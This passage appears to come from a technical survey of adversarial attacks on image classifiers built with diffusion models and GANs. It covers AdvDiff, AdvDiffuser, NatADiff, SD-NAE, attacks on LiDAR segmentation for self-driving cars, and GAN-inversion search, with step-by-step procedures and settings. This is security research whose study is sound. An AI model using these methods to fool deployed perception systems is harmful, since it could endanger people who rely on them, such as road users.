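Guidance of strength s raises the classifier's log-probability by s/4 and lowers the image's own log-probability by s²/8. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 2, and above that the loss is larger.

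A drop in log-probability that is obvious in one dimension can be hard to notice in an image with hundreds of pixels. If the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 digit were independent standard normal variables, the log-probability of one random draw would typically differ from the average by √(784/2), or about 20. Guidance at strength 10 lowers the log-probability by 12.5, which is within that ordinary variation.

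Guided sampling is exact in the example because the classifier's log-probability is a straight line. Real classifiers are curved, so guided sampling would not be exact even with perfect estimates. Suppose a half-noisy image can finish in two equally likely ways, and the classifier would give the wrong class 90% on one finished image and 10% on the other. Strength 2 should weight each outcome by the square of its probability, and the average of the squares is 0.41. The sampler has only the average probability, 0.5, and squares it to get 0.25. This gap varies between noisy images, so the gradients differ too, and the errors accumulate over the steps. At strength 1 there is no gap. Collins and colleagues make the general point that the guided distribution at each noise level is not the one that adding noise to the intended final images would produce.

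### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans remove the separate classifier by training one network to estimate noise both with and without a class label, randomly deleting the label from some training examples. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | y) / p(x_t), so the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores can replace a classifier's gradient. Using that difference in classifier guidance with strength ω gives the classifier-free formula introduced earlier. The result is not exactly the gradient of any classifier, because training does not force the network's outputs to be the gradient of a single function. Ho and Salimans argue that a step in this direction therefore cannot count as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier.

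The attacker has two separate controls. Classifier-free guidance moves the image towards the requested class without using the target model, and the target model's gradient moves it towards a wrong prediction.

### AdvDiff

The attack that Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) describe in *AdvDiff* combines the two. It needs a diffusion model that accepts class labels and white-box access to the target classifier, but no further training. The attacker chooses a true class y and a wrong class y_a, and the attack then runs as follows:

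1. Draw random starting noise x_T.
2. Take an ordinary reverse step with classifier-free guidance towards y, which gives x_{t−1}.
3. Shift the result towards the wrong class: x_{t−1} + s·σ_t²·∇ log f(y_a | x_{t−1}).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a finished image x₀ remains, and keep it if the classifier reports y_a.
5. Compute the classifier's gradient at the finished image, add it to the starting noise, and generate again: x_T + a·β_T²·∇ log f(y_a | x₀).

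Step 3 is classifier guidance with the wrong class, except that it takes the gradient at the point reached after the sampler adds its random noise, instead of at the mean. Dai and colleagues justify this by saying the two points should be close. They used a strength of s = 0.5 for MNIST and 0.7 for ImageNet.

Step 5 has a weaker justification. Dai and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule by treating the classifier's response as linear between the finished image x₀ and the starting noise x_T. But x_T is almost pure noise, very far from x₀, and nothing suggests that the response is linear over that distance. The step also ignores the sampling between x_T and x₀, whereas Song and colleagues' latent search traced how each entry of the latent vector affected the finished image.

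Dai and colleagues repeated the whole loop 10 times for digits and 5 times for ImageNet. Each round takes 500 denoising steps for a digit and 200 for an ImageNet picture, so the totals are up to 5,000 and 1,000 steps. More rounds raised the success rate, but each round is also another attempt, so the increase does not show that adjusting the noise helps. Dai and colleagues found that guidance during sampling already succeeded at a high rate, and they recommend few rounds because repeated adjustments make the pictures worse. The pictures came out noisy with either strength set to 10.

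The attack can also aim for any wrong answer instead of a chosen one. This untargeted version replaces the gradient for y_a with −∇ log f(y | x_{t−1}), which steers the picture towards a lower classifier probability for the true class y.

### The independence assumption

AdvDiff adds one term for the true label and another for the wrong one. Collins and colleagues point out that this assumes the two labels are independent given the noisy image, so that their probabilities multiply.

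The independence assumption holds automatically if the wrong label means the classifier's output on the noisy image, because that output depends only on that image. But the attacker cares about the output on the finished image. Suppose a noisy digit is equally likely to become a 7 or a 1, and the classifier is right about 99% of the time on finished digits. The true label is 7 half the time and the classifier outputs "1" half the time, so assuming independence gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of a real 7 that the classifier calls a 1. The actual chance is about 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, fifty times smaller.

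Nearly all the finished digits that the classifier calls a 1 are 1s, so the easiest way to satisfy the wrong-class term is to draw a 1, which would be a failed attack. The correct term would be the probability that the classifier answers "1" given that the picture will end up as a 7, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide. AdvDiff relies on the guidance towards 7 to stop the digit from changing class, and whether this works depends on the relative strengths of the two guidance terms.

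### Results on undefended classifiers

The table gives AdvDiff's success rates on normally trained classifiers. The pixel attack is PGD on MNIST and AutoAttack on ImageNet. Song and colleagues' search uses BigGAN on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST, LeNet-5 | MNIST, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Song and colleagues | 88.5% | 85.6% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
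| Dai and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These rates don't rely on human labels. For the digits, Dai and colleagues ran a separate study in which 20 people looked for pictures that showed a different digit from the requested one. Each person judged five pictures per class, which gave 1,000 judgements for each attack. People flagged a wrong digit in 102 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 for the GAN search. If those proportions hold for all successes, the rates against LeNet-5 fall to about 85% for AdvDiff and 51% for the GAN search, which widens the gap considerably.

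People in the study judged only 50 pictures per attack and were asked to look for faults, which probably made them stricter. Song and colleagues' crowd workers, who simply labelled each picture, confirmed the intended class far more often, so Dai and colleagues' figure for the GAN search probably understates how well the original method works.

For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues relied on automatic scores. The attack worsened the diffusion model's FID from 12.3 to 16.2, while the GAN search worsened BigGAN's from 19.3 to 25.4. Both increases are about a third, so AdvDiff's better final score comes from starting with a better generator. The Inception Score fell by about 11% for AdvDiff and 48% for BigGAN, but it is hard to interpret here because the attacked images may also fool Inception, the image classifier it depends on. In a transfer test, images made against ResNet-50 fooled Inception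 v3 14.9% of the time for AdvDiff and 35.3% for the GAN search, so some of BigGAN's larger drop may come from fooling the classifier rather than from worse pictures.

The targeted attack transfers weakly, which is a drawback for an attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights. The untargeted version transferred far better, fooling Inception v3 42.7% of the time and ResNet-152 52.0% of the time, up from 20.5%. Its FID was worse, at 22.8. Dai and colleagues explain that, unlike pushing towards a class, pushing away from the true class doesn't follow the diffusion model's own sampling process.

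### Pixel-attack steps between denoising steps

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) interferes with sampling more crudely. After each denoising step, the attack runs PGD on the partly denoised picture as if it were an ordinary photograph. The ℓ2 budget is a fraction λ of the noise scale at that step, so it shrinks as the picture becomes clean. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.4 and up to 25 PGD steps at each of 400 denoising steps for ImageNet, and λ = 0.1 and one PGD step at each of 100 denoising steps for CIFAR-10.

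In AdvDiff, the size of each push depends on the classifier's gradient, so the push shrinks to almost nothing once the classifier confidently predicts the wrong class. AdvDiffuser instead uses PGD, which takes steps of a fixed size however weak the gradient is, and stops applying it once the classifier gets the current image wrong. This attack is not derived from Bayes' rule. AdvDiffuser relies on the remaining denoising steps to remove any visible noise that PGD adds, while keeping the parts that fool the classifier.

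AdvDiffuser can also start from a photograph. It makes a mask with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a classifier's prediction depends on. Each step restores the highlighted regions from the original photograph, with a matching amount of noise, so the attack mostly changes the rest of the image. Because the mask comes from the classifier under attack, it protects the regions that classifier relies on. If the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the mask may protect the water and let the attack change the boat.

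Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with Song and colleagues' GAN search by generating CelebA faces from scratch and testing them on the same adversarially trained gender classifier. AdvDiffuser succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the GAN search. Its FID was 8.4 rather than 15.6, and it took 12.8 seconds per image rather than 23.6. The success rates do not take human labels into account.

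Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiffuser damages pictures more than AdvDiff does, with FIDs of 26.8 and 16.2 on ImageNet, which they attribute to PGD disturbing the sampling process. But AdvDiffuser is untargeted, and the untargeted version of AdvDiff scored 22.8, which reduces the gap from 10.6 to 4.0. Dai and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, and at least one of their other baselines looks weak. Their AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, succeeded against an undefended ResNet-50 95.1% of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues cite an accuracy of 0.0% for a normally trained ImageNet classifier at half that budget.

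Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue in *DiffAdvMAP* that earlier diffusion attacks are less effective overall because each was designed for specific attack conditions, and they propose a more flexible framework.

### Classifiers that have never seen noise

The target classifier was trained on clean photographs, but all of these attacks use its gradients on images that are still partly noise. Dhariwal and Nichol avoided this problem by training their guiding classifier on noisy images and giving it the noise level as an input. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) went further and trained such a classifier adversarially, and human raters clearly preferred the resulting images. An attacker can't do either, because the target has already been trained. Dai and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for the noisy steps, but its gradients would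 lead to its own mistakes instead of the target's.

Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the early steps because the images were too noisy for the classifier. Their formula makes this worse by giving the least reliable gradients the most weight, since the push in step 3 is proportional to σ_t², which is largest early in sampling under the usual noise schedule.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose that x_t is a noisy version of x₀ and the classifier's log-probability has slope 0.5 on clean images. A classifier that correctly allowed for the noise would have slope 0.5·α_t on x_t, because only a fraction α_t of the clean image remains in it. When α_t is 0.1, the correct slope is 0.05, but a classifier that treats x_t as a clean image still has slope 0.5, which is ten times too large.

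Collins and colleagues instead give the classifier the predicted clean image x̂₀, following earlier work on guidance without retraining. In the one-dimensional example, the best prediction of x₀ from x_t is α_t·x_t, so the classifier's log-probability becomes 0.5·α_t·x_t plus a constant, and its slope is exactly right. With a real, curved classifier, the slope is only approximately right. Early in sampling, x̂₀ is an average of all the clean images that the noisy image might become, so the classifier's input may be a blur halfway between a 7 and a 1. The attacker also has to backpropagate through the diffusion model, because x̂₀ depends on x_t through the noise estimate.

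A remedy that takes less computation is to begin guidance only once the picture has taken shape. Neither remedy trains the classifier to resist misleading gradients. Collins and colleagues observe that guiding with an ordinary classifier tends to produce a coherent picture that the classifier assigns to the desired class even though the picture does not show it. This helps an attacker but not someone who wants a picture of a goldfinch, though they argue that such pictures often contain the same small, hidden pixel changes as a norm-bounded attack.

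### LiDAR range images

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to the laser (LiDAR) scans that some self-driving cars use. Software can lay out one scan as a range image, here 64 by 1,024 pixels, in which each pixel holds a measured distance. A segmentation network then labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The attacker wants wrong labels across the scene, so the guidance uses the network's average error over all labelled pixels instead of the probability of one wrong class.

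Bouras and colleagues use a diffusion model that generates a scan to match a map of labels. The model works on a compressed version of the scan, so at each guided step a decoder converts the current state to a range image, the segmentation network labels it, and the attack computes the gradient of the error with respect to the compressed state. They rescale this gradient to length 1 and multiply it by a strength s, so every push has the same size. They leave the first half of the 50 sampling steps unguided so that the scene can take shape, and because the segmentation network was not trained on noisy scans. The sampler is deterministic, so running it again from the same noise without guidance gives a clean version of each attacked scan.

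They measured the damage as the relative fall in mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class, averaged over classes. They used a network called CENet for guidance and a second network, RangeNet++, to test transfer. FRID is a version of FID for range images.

| Attack | mIoU drop, CENet | mIoU drop, RangeNet++ | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
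| Guidance, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

As in the one-dimensional example, raising the strength of the guided attack does more damage but makes the scans less realistic. Starting a quarter of the way through sampling instead of halfway had a similar effect. At s = 6, the earlier start raised the drop on CENet from 46.8% to 53.6% and the FRID from 108.6 to 123.2.

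Guidance at s = 6 transfers better than SegPGD, a pixel attack designed for segmentation, when SegPGD uses its smallest budget. The two then do similar damage to CENet and have similar FRIDs. Bouras and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but with a budget of 0.016, SegPGD did more damage to both networks than the strongest guidance did, and its FRID was much lower. At its largest budget, 0.120, SegPGD does leave visible high-frequency noise in the scans, whereas the guided scans look smooth.

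The drops are also relative to very low starting scores. On unattacked generated scans, CENet's mIoU was only 9.2 out of 100 and RangeNet++'s was 18.9, which Bouras and colleagues attribute to both networks having learned from real scans. At s = 6, CENet's score therefore fell from 9.2 to about 4.9. The damage is clearer for common classes, with CENet's overlap score falling from 42.1 to 5.8 for cars and from 65.7 to 48.2 for road. Bouras and colleagues take the label map given to the generator as the truth, but the guidance may have altered a scan so much that the map no longer describes it. People can check whether a generated digit is still a 7 far more easily than whether a patch of distance readings still shows a parked car.

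## Adding features of another class and altering the prompt

An adversarial picture generated by a diffusion model has no source photograph, but it may still be almost identical to the picture the model would have generated without the attack. One can test this by running the sampler twice from the same starting noise, once with the push towards the wrong class and once without it. If the two pictures look the same and the classifier gets only the attacked one wrong, the attack has merely made a tiny change to a picture that the classifier would have classified correctly. Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff does this, and they designed their own attack, NatADiff, to avoid it. Other researchers leave the sampling steps alone and alter the prompt.

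### The hidden-perturbation objection

Such a picture is still an unrestricted adversarial example under Song and colleagues' definition. But researchers turned to generators partly to find errors that pixel attacks miss, and a defence against small pixel changes might work against these pictures too.

Collins and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifier's gradient, which leads to the nearest region that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Pixel attacks have shown that such regions lie imperceptibly close to ordinary photographs, so the sampler can satisfy both the classifier and the diffusion model by making a normal picture with an invisible change.

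In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary classifier guidance, which aims to produce an image of the requested class. They used a ResNet-50 trained only on clean photographs to steer a diffusion model towards "indigo bird", and tracked the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier is confident in the requested class. The loss became low even in a run where the guidance failed. In another test, they started from a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. A classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the requested bird, but the ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

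Shen and colleagues also prove why noise helps. Suppose that a loss never exceeds C, and average it over random noise of standard deviation β added to the image. However jagged the original loss was, the averaged loss cannot change by more than

C·√(2/π) / β ≈ 0.8·C / β

per unit of distance in the image. A classifier trained on noisy images approximates this average, so a tiny change cannot swing its answer far. The limit weakens as β shrinks, which means that the protection fades in the last sampling steps, when almost no noise remains.

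Vaeth (2024), in *GradCheck*, found that gradients from classifiers not trained on noisy images are often unstable from step to step, and that stabilising them improves the pictures. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) likewise reports that a robust classifier's gradients point in similar directions at neighbouring noise levels, while a non-robust classifier's do not. Normal training does little to prevent this instability. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof that a developer could change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

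These studies show that an ordinary classifier's gradient can lead to hidden changes, but they did not examine AdvDiff's pictures. The objection would fail for AdvDiff if its pictures typically differed from their unguided versions by far more than the usual pixel budgets, or if they still fooled classifiers after a small crop or rotation, which often destroys a pixel attack. The example pairs that Collins and colleagues show differ only slightly. They also averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each attacked image, which lowered AdvDiff's targeted success rate from 99.6% to 35.2% and PGD's from 99.4% to 14.5%. Untargeted AdvDiff's rate fell less, from 99.9% to 65.8%.

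The remaining 35.2% is close to the average rate, 31.4%, at which eight other classifiers misread the same targeted AdvDiff pictures. When the attack targeted Inception v3 or ViT-H, a large transformer network, instead of ResNet-50, the average over the other eight was still 34 to 35%. Because the rate barely depends on which classifier was attacked, it probably reflects how often classifiers misread this generator's pictures without any attack. If so, the targeted attack hardly transfers to other classifiers, as the objection predicts.

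The setup may exaggerate the problem, though. In Collins and colleagues' version of AdvDiff, the classifier's gradient acts only during the last 200 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels, when the sampler has already settled the composition and guidance can change little except fine detail. The transformation test is also imperfect, because AutoAttack makes tiny changes and still succeeded 79.4% of the time.

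### How NatADiff borrows features

Collins and colleagues start from the errors that classifiers make on ordinary photographs. Their main reference is ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 after filtering a large collection for pictures that fool classifiers. ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. It labels another, of a snail, as a cockroach, and the gradient suggests that it responds to the dark oval formed by the snail and its shadow. The photographs contain no added perturbation, and different classifiers often get the same ones wrong, probably because they have learned the same misleading cues.

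NatADiff tries to produce such cues on purpose. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a tiger that the classifier calls toilet paper, one of the pairs in the paper. The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, with 200 sampling steps. At each guided step, it works as follows:

1. Predict the finished picture from the current noisy one.
2. Make several transformed copies of that prediction, run the classifier on each, and average the raw scores.
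3. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of "toilet paper" from the averaged scores, and rescale it to length 1. Call the result g.
4. Combine g with the model's own text guidance and take a denoising step.

The transformations in step 2 weaken perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions. These stop working when the picture shifts, but a visible white roll remains in every copy. Suppose each copy's gradient has a part of length 1 that all copies share and a part of length 4 in a direction specific to that copy. If those directions are independent, averaging the gradients of 16 copies shrinks the second part to about 4/√16 = 1, while the shared part stays at 1.

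Step 4 uses this formula for the noise estimate:

n̂ = n̂(x_t) + (1 − μ)·ω·v_true + μ·ρ·v_both − s·β_t·g

Here n̂(x_t) is the estimate without a prompt, and β_t is the amount of noise in x_t. The vector v_true is the change in the estimate when the model receives the prompt "tiger", and v_both is the change when it receives "toilet paper and tiger". The attacker sets four weights:

- ω = 7.5 is the strength of the guidance towards the true class.
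- ρ = 7.5 is the strength of the guidance towards the two classes together.
- μ = 0.2 divides the text guidance between them.
- s is the strength of the classifier's push: 50 against ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and 100 against ViT-H.

With these values, v_true gets a weight of 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 and v_both gets 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. Setting μ to 0 leaves only the true-class prompt and the classifier's gradient, the same combination as in AdvDiff. Collins and colleagues say v_both points to the "intersection" of the classes, but a prompt that joins two nouns with "and" describes a picture containing both things rather than a tiger that looks a little like toilet paper.

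Strong pushes can leave the unfinished image in a state that the diffusion model handles badly, so the attack repeats some steps. This technique, time-travel sampling, denoises the image by one step, adds noise to return it to the previous level, and denoises it again:

x_t = a·x_{t−1} + b·ε, where a = α_t / α_{t−1} and b² = β_t² − a²·β_{t−1}²

The values of a and b restore exactly the noise level that the model was trained to handle at step t. NatADiff denoises five times at each step between noise levels 800 and 500, and applies the classifier's gradient only from level 700 down. If the final image does not fool the classifier, it repeats the process with a larger s, for up to five attempts. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 13.5 for AdvDiff and 0.3 for PGD.

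### Success, transfer and natural errors

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 ImageNet pictures in each run. They chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, according to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. The table gives results for attacks on ResNet-50. The transfer column gives the average over eight other classifiers, two of which were adversarially trained. The DiffAttack and ACA attacks use a diffusion model to edit an existing photograph.

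| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Average transfer | FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff, random class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
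| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the picture any label other than the requested class, with no human check. NatADiff does about as well as the other attacks on ResNet-50, and its pictures transfer much better to other classifiers. ViT-H, which has a different architecture, misclassified 45.3% of NatADiff's similar-class pictures made against ResNet-50, compared with 29.7% of AdvDiff's. On Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, NatADiff's similar-class pictures made against a ResNet-50 fooled a transformer 35.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for AdvDiff's.

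If classifiers misclassify about a third of the generator's images anyway, the 5.7% for real photographs is too low a baseline for these rates. NatADiff's gain with random classes would then be closer to 20 percentage points than 46.

The borrowed features contribute less to the gain than the attack's description suggests. With μ = 0, average transfer was 46.7%, so the other changes, including the transformations, the repeated steps and the earlier start, account for about 15 of the 20 points gained over AdvDiff. Steering towards both classes added about 5. Without the transformations, transfer was 42.4%.

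A lower FID to ImageNet-A is meant to show that attacked pictures are closer to natural errors. NatADiff scored 77.3 with random classes, against 92.4 for AdvDiff, but its similar-class version, which transfers best, scored 95.9. Collins and colleagues suggest that natural errors often blend unrelated classes, which random targets imitate better. The random-class pictures are also of lower quality, as measured by FID to ordinary photographs. DiffAttack and ACA scored about as well as NatADiff, although neither aims to copy natural errors. Collins and colleagues attribute this to a low FID between ImageNet-A and the photographs those attacks edit, but their results put that FID at 94.7, one of the highest in the table. Some other property of the edited pictures must explain the scores, so a low score is weak evidence that an attack reproduces the causes of natural errors.

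Among random-class attacks, those on ViT-H transferred best, at 70.0% on average. Collins and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because the images had visible defects that raised the success rate. The images' FID to ordinary photographs was 88.0.

### Changing the meaning of a word

*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the starting noise and sampling process fixed and changes what the model receives as a prompt. Stable Diffusion splits a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its token embedding. A text encoder then combines these into a text embedding, which guides every denoising step. SD-NAE adjusts only the token embedding for "cat", which slightly changes the word's meaning to the model, so it generates a slightly different cat.

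Write e for the original embedding of "cat", ê for the altered one, and G(z, ê) for the picture that Stable Diffusion makes from starting noise z. The attack lowers

−log f(y_a | G(z, ê)) + λ·R(ê, e)

where y_a is again the wrong class. The first term rewards the error, and R, which grows as the embedding moves, keeps the word close to its usual meaning. The attacker can set λ to 0 when taking only a few steps, because the embedding then cannot move far. Song and colleagues' GAN search did the reverse, holding the class fixed and adjusting the latent vector.

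Lin and colleagues tested the attack on 10 easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with 20 runs for each. ResNet-50 classified every starting picture correctly, so the generator's initial failures could not inflate the success rate. The attack succeeded if ResNet-50 misclassified the picture at any step, which happened in 87 of the 200 runs (43.5%). Changing the starting noise instead succeeded 10% of the time, and changing the whole text embedding succeeded 20% of the time. The pictures varied in colour, background, viewing angle and style.

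To show that small changes preserve the class, Lin and colleagues moved a token embedding by increasing amounts in a random direction, and the subject stayed recognisable while the change was small. An attack instead moves the embedding in whichever direction makes the classifier output another class, which can mean making the subject look less like its original class.

*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) also optimises token embeddings and adds momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

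### Comparing each picture with an unattacked twin

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise SD-NAE for sending the classifier's gradient back through the entire sampling process. The search may then make the diffusion model draw the wrong thing, which is hard to tell apart from fooling the classifier. They define the task as finding a picture that fits a written instruction but makes the classifier give a conflicting answer. They identify three gaps in such instructions: the same words can describe many different pictures, details of the setting are missing, and the boundary of a correct answer is unclear.

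Hu and colleagues address the first gap by looking ahead, to avoid the unreliable gradients that AdvDiff gets from noisy images. They run up to four large denoising steps to get a rough version of the finished picture, compute the gradient from it, and then go back and take the ordinary small step. With ViT-B, a smaller transformer, as the attacked classifier, the average success rate rose from 43.3% without looking ahead to 60.1% with up to four large steps.

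To address the second gap, they weaken the text guidance near the edges of the picture so the background can vary. This raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% under a tight limit on changes but made no difference under a loose one.

The third gap affects how to count success. A classifier that calls a great white shark a tiger shark has made only a small error. Hu and colleagues therefore use WordNet, a database of how word meanings relate, to group ImageNet's classes under broader labels. For the prompt "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is not a kind of boat.

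They also require the attack to produce an unattacked twin of each picture. Their relative success rate is the share of correctly classified twins whose attacked versions fool the classifier. This excludes the generator's ordinary failures, which the NatADiff figures include. They measure the difference between each attacked picture and its twin with LPIPS, a neural-network score in which 0 means identical.

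Hu and colleagues made six pictures for each label and tested them on six classifiers. The table gives average relative success for attacks on ResNet-50, which is one of the six. VENOM is another diffusion-based attack.

| Attack | Success, exact ImageNet labels | LPIPS | Success, broader labels | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 0.046 | 1.8% | 0.011 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 0.457 | 31.8% | 0.308 |
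| VENOM | 34.4% | 0.023 | 34.9% | 0.043 |
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 0.031 | 47.9% | 0.033 |

SD-NAE's success rate fell by a third under the broader labels and the new method's fell by almost a quarter, so a good share of the successes on exact labels were probably confusions between similar classes. AdvDiff's average of 4.9% over six classifiers seems to come from a poor reimplementation. An attack that always fooled ResNet-50 and never transferred would average 16.7%, so this version fooled ResNet-50 less than a third of the time, compared with 99.6% for Collins and colleagues' version.

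The low LPIPS scores raise the hidden-perturbation objection again. To keep the picture faithful to its instruction, Hu and colleagues limit the ℓ2 distance between the attacked and unattacked sampling paths, so the attack makes a bounded change around a generated picture. But the bound applies during diffusion, not to the final pixels, and some changes are visible, such as fog around a castle. SD-NAE's images differ much more from their unattacked counterparts, so they are less likely to be cases of hidden perturbation, but it is also harder to assume that they still match their labels.

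The attack also extends to 3D objects and to models that answer questions about pictures. It fooled ResNet-50 on 92.2% of the 3D objects that the classifier had recognised beforehand, but that was only 21.5% of all the objects. The question-answering models had to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. Pictures made to fool a small version of CLIP fooled LLaVA-1.5-7B 22.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 35.1% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 pictures.

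### Pictures that show both classes

If an image includes enough of the wrong class, the classifier's answer may no longer be an error. For example, if a picture shows a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper, a classifier that must give one label and answers "toilet paper" has named an object in the picture. Brown and colleagues' contest rules would exclude the picture if even one judge were unsure. The school bus photograph is different because it contains snowbanks, which are associated with snowplows, but no snowplow. NatADiff's prompt names the wrong class, so the model may add the object itself as well as features associated with it.

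When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, average transfer from ResNet-50 rose from 46.7% to 65.9%, and the Inception Score improved. But at high values of μ, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong class replaced the true one entirely. If every unexpected label counts as a success, both failures raise the success rate. The value of μ at which these failures appeared varied between pairs of classes, and Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after looking through the pictures.

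They then tested that setting by showing 22 people 60 randomly chosen pictures made against ResNet-50. The pictures came from 148 classes that are easy to recognise, because untrained people struggle with labels such as dog breeds. Participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7%, and neither in 2%. If the other 9% were all among the transfer successes, the random-class success rate would fall from 51.8% to about 43%.

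The question put to participants limits what this study can show. Collins and colleagues asked whether each picture contained the true class, the wrong class or neither, so a person who saw both could not report it. Naming the two candidates also makes the true class easier to spot than it would be without a prompt. The similar-class attack often targets a similar dog breed, and people are least reliable at telling such breeds apart. Results from the easy classes are least informative about these cases.

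Lin and colleagues define a natural adversarial example by human judgement, but their 43.5% counts any picture that ResNet-50 misclassified. Hu and colleagues use the unattacked twin in place of human labels. If a classifier recognises the twin and the attacked picture looks almost the same, the correct label has probably not changed. This inference is reasonable at an LPIPS of 0.03 but weak at SD-NAE's 0.457. Tramèr and colleagues showed with digits that even a small change can alter the correct label, and nobody in this comparison labelled the attacked pictures directly.

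Collins and colleagues point out that a real attacker could look through the finished pictures and discard any that had changed class. Their published success rates include those pictures.

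## Editing a real photograph in latent space

An attacker can also start from a labelled photograph. The attack inverts the photograph to a latent vector, then changes the vector until the classifier mislabels the decoded image. A small change should leave the subject the same, so researchers usually give the edited image the photograph's label without asking anyone to check it.

### Inverting a GAN with a second network

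Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on unlabelled images and then trained an inverter, a network that maps an image to a latent vector. The inverter I learns to lower

‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ·‖z − I(G(z))‖

where G is the generator, x is a real image and z is a random latent vector. The first term makes the generator reproduce an image from the inverter's vector. The second makes the inverter recover the vector behind a generated image, which keeps its outputs in the part of latent space where the generator was trained. For images, λ was 1.

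The attack looks for the nearest latent vector whose image changes the classifier's answer:

1. Compute the photograph's vector, z′ = I(x).
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors within 0.01 of z′, generate an image from each, and classify it.
3. If no answer changes, sample from the next ring outwards, which is also 0.01 wide, and repeat.
4. When some answers change, keep the vector closest to z′.

The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), which has no gradients to follow. The average distance needed to fool LeNet, a small neural network, was 1.61, whereas two random vectors of 64 entries, the length used for MNIST digits, are typically about √128 ≈ 11 apart. The search is slow because covering a distance of 1.61 at this setting takes 161 rings and about 805,000 classifications per image. A second version, which starts with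 a wide range and repeatedly halves it, was about four times faster.

More accurate classifiers took larger changes to fool. Over 100 test digits, a random forest with 90.45% accuracy was fooled at an average distance of 1.24. LeNet, with 98.71% accuracy, required a larger change than the random forest did for 78% of the digits. Distance also increased with accuracy across 80 other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

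The larger changes also made the digits less convincing. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people thought that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet. The study didn't ask participants which digit they saw. The attack counts as a success whenever the classifier labels the new image differently from the original, so turning a 5 into a real 3 would count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that they saw the class change in some cases.

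The problem is clearer in their second test, on small photographs of churches and towers. To make a classifier with 71.3% accuracy switch from "church" to "tower", the edits sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings. In one case they turned a tree into a tower, so "tower" may be a fair label for the edited picture.

The inverter limits the attack too, because a poor inversion starts the search in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues got better results when they refined the inverter's vector separately for each image. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem in a later attack that edits images with StyleGAN2, where GAN inversion introduces reconstruction errors. It also notes that a generator that makes only faces can't be used to edit other photographs.

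### Running a diffusion model backwards
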